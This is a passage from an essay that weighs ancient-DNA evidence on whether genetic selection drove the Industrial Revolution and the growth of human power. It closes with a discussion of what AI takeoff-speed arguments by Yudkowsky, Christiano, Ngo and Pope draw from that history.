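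The missing signal is still a problem for the strong version of the theory. If selection for wealth raised such a trait by 0.6 in England, and the rich had similar advantages across much of Europe, the scores should have risen in many countries at once. The ancient DNA shows no sign of that. A defender could reply that England was exceptional, but that fits poorly with the records of family size. A defender could also reply that the selected trait, perhaps patience or a dislike of violence, has little to do with schooling and intelligence scores. In that case, a rising schooling score wouldn't be good evidence for the theory either.

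Moav nevertheless cites the ancient DNA as support, describing a rise in the schooling score over the 8,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. Most of that rise had happened by Roman times, some 1,800 years before industry arrived. Galor and Moav's theory starts with the first farmers, so the rise may have been one of the conditions for industry, but it can't explain why industry arrived when it did.

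### Tests on medieval skeletons

*Genomic Evidence for Clark's Theory of the Industrial Revolution* (Piffer and Connor, 2025) tests for the trend directly, using 600 genomes from Belgium, Denmark, England, Germany and the Netherlands, dating from the eighth to the nineteenth century. It reports a statistically significant rise in the schooling score. *Cognitive evolution in Western Europe*, a sympathetic article in Aporia by the anthropologist Frost, reports that the score didn't clearly change until about 1350, then rose by a little over three-quarters of a standard deviation by 1850.

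Chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large. If 300 people came from before 1350 and 300 from after, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.08. Systematic errors are a bigger worry. If the early skeletons came mostly from Denmark and the later ones mostly from England, any difference in score between Danes and English people, whether real or caused by biased weights, would look like a change over time. Frost mentions neither a correction for ancestry nor a check with East Asian or family-based weights, the tests that made the older trend in Akbari's data credible.

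The social mix of a cemetery sample can change too. If friars scored half a standard deviation above everyone else and their share of the skeletons rose from 10% to 30%, the average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations without any evolution. Frost agrees that researchers should control for the status of the dead. He thinks the bias probably hides part of the rise, because elite remains survive better and should be overrepresented among the oldest skeletons. That may be true of some cemeteries, but researchers need to check each one.

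The reported rise also fits Clark's mechanism poorly. A gain of 0.75 in 500 years is 0.0375 per generation. To produce that with the Suffolk differential of 0.22, the schooling score would need a correlation of about 0.17 with wealth in every generation, among wives as well as husbands. Such a correlation isn't absurd, but the timing is wrong, because the rich had lost their advantage in family size by 1700 or 1780 and Frost describes a steady rise until 1850. So either the rise has another cause or part of it isn't real.

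An earlier version of the study used 269 genomes from Cambridge and the surrounding area. Frost's *The Great Cognitive Advance* reports a rapid rise from the 1300s onward, but adds that there were too few genomes from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries for a century-by-century analysis. Those are the centuries when wills and parish registers allow the best test of Clark's theory.

*Genetic Selection After the Black Death* also analysed 269 people from medieval Cambridge and found no significant difference in the schooling score before and after the plague of 1347–51. The later average was 0.08 standard deviations lower, but with so few people the study could have missed a true rise of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out a slow change. The differences between social groups are harder to reconcile with Clark's theory, which predicts that successful merchants carried the favoured alleles. Prosperous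 merchants had the lowest scores, and friars, who took vows of chastity and weren't supposed to have children, had the highest. However, the groups were small, and Cambridge attracted unusually scholarly friars.

Frost goes further and treats the rise in the score as an equal rise in intelligence, so that the top 1% of people in 1850 were as clever as the top 0.1% had been in 1000. Even Piffer (2025), reviewing an earlier manuscript by Connor, called it an open question whether a difference of one standard deviation in scores between populations means the same difference in IQ. If the score has a correlation of 0.22 with intelligence, and intelligence rose only as much as that correlation predicts, then about 0.17% of people in 1850, rather than 1%, would have reached the level that 0.1% reached in 1000.

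In that manuscript, *Genomic Testing of Clark's Theory of the British Industrial Revolution*, Connor (2025) asked whether the predicted trend could be detected in ancient DNA. Futschik (2025), a statistician who reviewed it, noted that uncertain dates of death make this harder. Connor later withdrew the manuscript because of a mathematical error, but a simple calculation still gives a rough answer to the question. To detect a rise of 0.15 in a score with a standard error of 0.05, researchers would need about 800 English genomes from before the rise and 800 from after it, with the two groups matched for ancestry and social status. For the smaller rise of 0.09, they would need more than 2,000 in each group.

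## Did human power grow while minds stayed fixed?

The evidence that selection helped cause the Industrial Revolution is weak, but that doesn't prove the unchanged-brain premise, which has a strict and a weak form. In the strict form, the genetic basis of human thinking did not change at all over recorded history. Gould's remark that people built civilisation with "the same body and brain" is the best-known example. In the weak form, it did change, but too little or at the wrong time to explain how much more people can now do.

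Both forms are about genes, since brains did change. Learning to read trains part of the visual system to recognise words, which no brain did before writing existed. Better childhood conditions also seem to have enlarged brains in twentieth-century Massachusetts.

### No change at all?

Human minds almost certainly did not stay strictly fixed, because genetic drift alone would have changed them somewhat. In the earlier example of a trait with 10,000 relevant places in the genome, drift typically moved the average by 0.14 standard deviations in 400 generations. In the 200 generations since the first writing, it would typically move the average up or down by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points.

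Selection makes the strict form even less likely. The alleles that now predict higher test scores spread fastest when people in Babylon and Greece were already writing. The strict form could be true only if those alleles, together with drift, had no net effect on how ancient people thought. Nobody can test that directly, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. In Iceland, alleles linked to schooling became rarer even within a single century.

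### Genes and growth on different timetables

The weak form is harder to dismiss. According to the standard long-run estimates, which the economist Angus Maddison began and others have updated, world output per person is now more than ten times its 1820 level. Population grew from about one billion to eight billion over roughly the same period, so total output grew about a hundredfold.

The table compares the intelligence score in West Eurasia with world population. The population figures are rough, and the first two score figures combine the published total with a rate Reich gave in an interview.

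| Period | Rise in the score (standard deviations) | Population multiplied by | Some of what was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–2000 BC | about 0.3 | 10 | Cities, states, writing |
| 2000 BC–AD 1 | about 0.4 | 4 | Iron tools, alphabets, large empires |
| AD 1–1800 | close to 0 | 5 | Printing, ocean trade, modern science |
| Since 1800 | no known rise | 8 | Industry, electricity, computers |

If selection had returned to its Bronze Age peak in 1800 and stayed there, the score would have risen by 0.045 standard deviations by now. That equals 0.15 IQ points if we count only what the score predicts, or 1.5 points if selection acted on intelligence itself. Changes in living conditions added about 14 points to IQ test scores between 1932 and 1978 alone. Genetic change since 1800 therefore can't explain the growth in human power over the same period.

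An earlier genetic change could still have been a precondition for industry, but it doesn't explain the timing.

### Farming began many times

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reich described an older natural experiment. Nearly everyone alive today gets most of their ancestry from a population that lived about 70,000 years ago. Its descendants had reached New Guinea by about 40,000 years ago and the Americas by about 15,000 years ago. As far as anyone knows, none of them farmed until the last 12,000 years. Then peoples in the Near East, East Asia, New Guinea, Africa and the Americas began to farm, several without contact with the others.

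Reich calls this a "very long fuse". If groups that had lived apart for tens of thousands of years could all invent farming, their common ancestors probably already had the necessary mental abilities. Some of these groups also built cities and states. The city of Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, grew huge without metal tools, wheeled transport or animals to pull loads. Its builders' ancestors had separated from those of East Asians at least 20,000 years ago, and from those of West Eurasians about 40,000 years ago.

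This comparison counts strongly against the idea that farming depended on one particular new mutation. A mutation that arose in the Near East could not have reached Mexico before people there began to grow maize. In 2016, Reich's laboratory also looked for an earlier mutation that might have made everyone "modern". It searched the genome for places where nearly all living people share a recent common ancestor, as they would after a completed sweep. It found no place where that ancestor lived within about the last 400,000 years. Reich acknowledges that many small genetic changes could still have added up, because they wouldn't leave such a trace.

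The comparison is a weaker test of what happened after farming began. States usually appeared thousands of years later, so farming could have favoured similar alleles in several places before any of them had a state. Barton and colleagues found similar trends in East and West Eurasia, which makes this a real possibility.

People who were able to farm went tens of thousands of years without doing it, and climate may explain the delay. Climate scientists told Reich that the last 12,000 years have been unusually warm and stable compared with the rest of the past two million years. A change in the world's climate would affect every continent at about the same time, whereas populations separated for so long would have no obvious reason to cross a genetic threshold within a few thousand years of each other. Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that climate could explain farming in such different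 environments, and Reich agreed that the coincidence was very surprising.

### Industry within a lifetime

Change came faster in East Asia. Japan set out to build modern industry after a change of government in 1868, and in 1905 its navy destroyed a Russian fleet. On Maddison's estimates, Japanese output per person then rose about sixfold between 1950 and 1973, less than one generation. South Korea's rose more than tenfold between 1960 and 2000. North Korea had the same ancestral population but is now many times poorer than the South. Three generations of separation are far too few for genetic change to explain that gap.

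So a population can industrialise without changing genetically at the same time, and without descending from the prosperous English families whose wills Clark studied. But Japan and Korea had dense farming for many centuries before they industrialised, and Moav argues that successful families in China also left more descendants. A defender of the genetic theory can therefore say that selection had already prepared East Asians to industrialise.

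Reich's remarks about other groups weaken this reply. The Khoisan of southern Africa and the rainforest hunter-gatherers of central Africa get much of their ancestry from lineages that split from those of other people some 200,000 years ago or more. Many of their ancestors were foragers until recently, yet Reich notes that people from these groups can go to college and do everything that others do. His observation is not evidence about group averages, but it makes it hard to believe that modern education requires special genetic preparation through farming.

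The East Asian cases also involve copying, which is easier than inventing. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year, compared with 3% in Australia, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. At those rates, an economy doubles in 9 years instead of 23. Knowledge explains such fast catch-up much better than genes do, because alleles can't spread between populations that have hardly any children together and knowledge can. This still leaves open what the first inventors needed.

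### The Bronze Age objection

The best case for a genetic contribution concerns a much earlier period. The intelligence score rose fastest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, while states and writing were spreading through parts of West Eurasia. If selection acted on intelligence itself, the rise of 0.4 in the score would correspond to about 13 IQ points. People as intelligent as the top one in 740 had been before would have become about 13 times as common. A kingdom with that many more potential engineers and administrators might well have achieved more.

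Genes and culture can also drive each other, as milk digestion and cattle herding did. States may likewise have rewarded people who planned well, who then made the states stronger. In a loop like this, even a small genetic change might have a large effect, and asking whether genes or culture caused the growth in human power would make little sense.

The timing supports only part of this story. Mesopotamia and Egypt had writing more than 5,000 years ago, before the peak in selection, so states may have caused the selection rather than the reverse. The order is uncertain because Reich at one point dated the start of the strongest period to 5,000 years ago. Location is a bigger problem, because Reich's examples of the populations in the study include Britain between 4,000 and 3,500 years ago, which had no writing or Mesopotamian-style states. If the score rose there too, the cause was probably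 something more widespread, such as farming, disease or denser settlement.

A strong feedback loop should also have sped up as societies became more complex. Instead, the score stopped rising about 2,000 years ago, while technology kept improving, eventually much faster. The 13-point gain is also the high estimate, and it falls to about 1.3 points if we count only what the score predicts. The weak form is therefore well supported for the last 2,000 years and very well supported since 1800, but it is unproven for the Bronze and Iron Ages.

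### Henrich's collective brain

Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their power mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations. Starting from scratch, no single person could invent a kayak, a bow or a safe way to prepare a poisonous root. Each generation copies what worked, often without knowing why, and adds a few improvements. Henrich calls the people who learn from one another a "collective brain", which can become more capable as it grows even if its members' individual abilities stay the same.

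He turned the idea into a formula in 2004. Suppose that in each generation everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies are usually worse than the original, by a typical amount *α*. But luck and experiment spread the results by an amount *β*, so someone occasionally does better. The group's average skill then changes each generation by

*β*(0.58 + ln *N*) − *α*

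If *α* is seven times *β*, a group of about 600 people just maintains its skill. A group of 4,000 improves and a group of 100 gets worse, although individuals learn equally well in all three. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Archaeologists dispute how much skill they lost and whether a small population was the reason.

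The accuracy of copying also matters. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten rounds of copying on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses this example to explain why culture might suddenly become much more useful once a species is good enough at learning. Writing and schools improve copying without genetic change, but a small genetic gain in attention or memory could also improve it.

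Henrich's account therefore doesn't require the strict form. He argues that culture has shaped human genes for a very long time, for example through cooking, which reduced the digestion that food required. He can accept that genetic change occurred while explaining the recent growth in human power differently.

Patel saw a tension between Henrich's work and the ancient DNA. Hunter-gatherers had to know how to find food, make shelters and do much else, while a specialist in a modern city can get by with a narrow skill. One might therefore expect civilisation to have relaxed or even reversed selection for intelligence. Reich guessed that Henrich might have expected hunter-gatherers to have high scores, but said the data suggested the opposite. The trend is a problem for that prediction but not for Henrich's main theory, because a collective brain can grow whether its members become slightly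 cleverer or slightly duller.

Shared knowledge explains why growth can be so fast and why it spreads between unrelated peoples. Historians still need institutions, prices, politics and perhaps luck to explain why industry began in Britain rather than China, which had a much larger population, or why North and South Korea diverged.

### What writers on AI take from this history

Some writers use the history of human power to predict how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks from advanced AI, compares progress to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The reaction grows slowly if each neutron leads to slightly more than one new neutron, and explodes if each leads to many more. He likens human progress to the slow reaction, because people used their discoveries to make further discoveries but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An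 AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking, so he expects it to improve much faster.

He illustrates the difference with computer chips. Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and the whole series of doublings would finish within 36 months. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how much may depend on whether the thinkers can improve too, and doesn't take it as a forecast.

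Yudkowsky recognises that this argument depends only on the weak form. He writes that "essentially constant human brain architectures" produced all known technological progress, but mentions Clark's theory as a small caveat. He also accepts that the hundredfold acceleration proposed in 2007 leaves some room for genetic gains over the last ten thousand years, but argues that no such change came close to redesigning the brain. By his calculation, a new mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations, or about 19,000 years, to spread through a population of 100,000. He contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a complex new mechanism in a day.

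The 2026 ancient-DNA study doesn't undermine that contrast. Yudkowsky's claim that people had no way to use their gains to get bigger brains is slightly too strong, since brain size in Massachusetts increased 7% over 40 years. But that kind of gain can't keep compounding.

A more serious difficulty is that the same history can support the opposite forecast. If people increased their output a hundredfold with nearly the same brains, perhaps brainpower wasn't limiting them, and better minds would add less than Yudkowsky expects. He discusses a version of this objection himself. Most of our advantage over chimpanzees may have come from a single step, when our ancestors began to share and accumulate knowledge, and an AI trained on that knowledge can't repeat that step.

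Yudkowsky replies that humans may have completed only a small part of the big step. AIs could copy whole skills from one to another, while people have to explain them in words. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing began, which would be odd if the step were already complete. These are reasonable points, but the question can't be settled from history, which includes almost no cases of everyone's brain getting much better. Yudkowsky turns instead to the growth of brains over millions of years for evidence of what such an improvement does, and that part of his case doesn't depend on either form of the premise.

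Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued for a more gradual transition in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The rapid rise of humans after their split from chimpanzees seems to count against this, but Christiano argued that evolution selected for surviving children, not for technology, so technological ability could increase suddenly while the trait under selection changed smoothly. AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so he expected it to rise more smoothly. This argument also does not depend on either form, since it concerns changes long before recorded history.

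Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky objected that brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting other people were general enough to build nuclear plants. He said the extra mental techniques "didn't require new brainware". His objection does depend on the weak form holding, and for much longer than recorded history. Reich's long fuse supports it for farming, but nobody has shown that later genetic changes contributed nothing to science.

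*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions the other half of Christiano's comparison. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. If they overlook one for years while computers get faster, discovering it could cause a sudden jump. This objection is about how people do research, so it doesn't depend on whether their genes changed.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) replies to Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, who had warned that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods for keeping it safe failed. People often support this idea by pointing to the sudden rise of humans. Pope argues that humans rose so fast because culture let them pass on what they learned, whereas before culture nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died.

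Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Nearly all of this learning is lost when a person dies, but even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers don't discard nearly all of what a system learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump in AI. He still thinks that AI could improve very fast once it does much of the research on AI, but for different reasons.

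The argument needs only the weak form of the claim, because it attributes the breadth of human abilities to culture rather than to a small change in the brain, so modest genetic change since farming doesn't threaten it. The figure of 100,000 is much less secure, because selection can act on thousands of alleles in one generation, and a brain update is not a comparable unit. Many animals also learn from their parents, so not everything each generation learned was wasted. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts for the sake of argument that culture explains the human case, but objects that this wouldn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI. It argues that a standard strict enough to rule out evolution would also rule out most historical comparisons.

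### Is there room at the top?

Ancient DNA suggests that selection on the immune system was much stronger than selection on intelligence. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems as intelligent as possible and don't have to give them immune systems. In the 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether this means that intelligence could go far beyond the human level.

Reich answered that there is "more room at the top for a lot of these traits", including height. Stronger selection on any of them would move the average, though probably at the expense of something else. In the earlier example of a trait with 10,000 equal alleles, someone with every helpful copy would be 100 standard deviations above average. No such person could exist, because the effects would stop simply adding together long before that, but the figure gives an idea of how much variation is available.

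Patel's argument is stronger if human brains changed, because a trait that selection can still raise has not reached its limit. Researchers can't determine a machine's limit from human genes, because a machine doesn't have to fit its brain through a birth canal or run it on energy from food.
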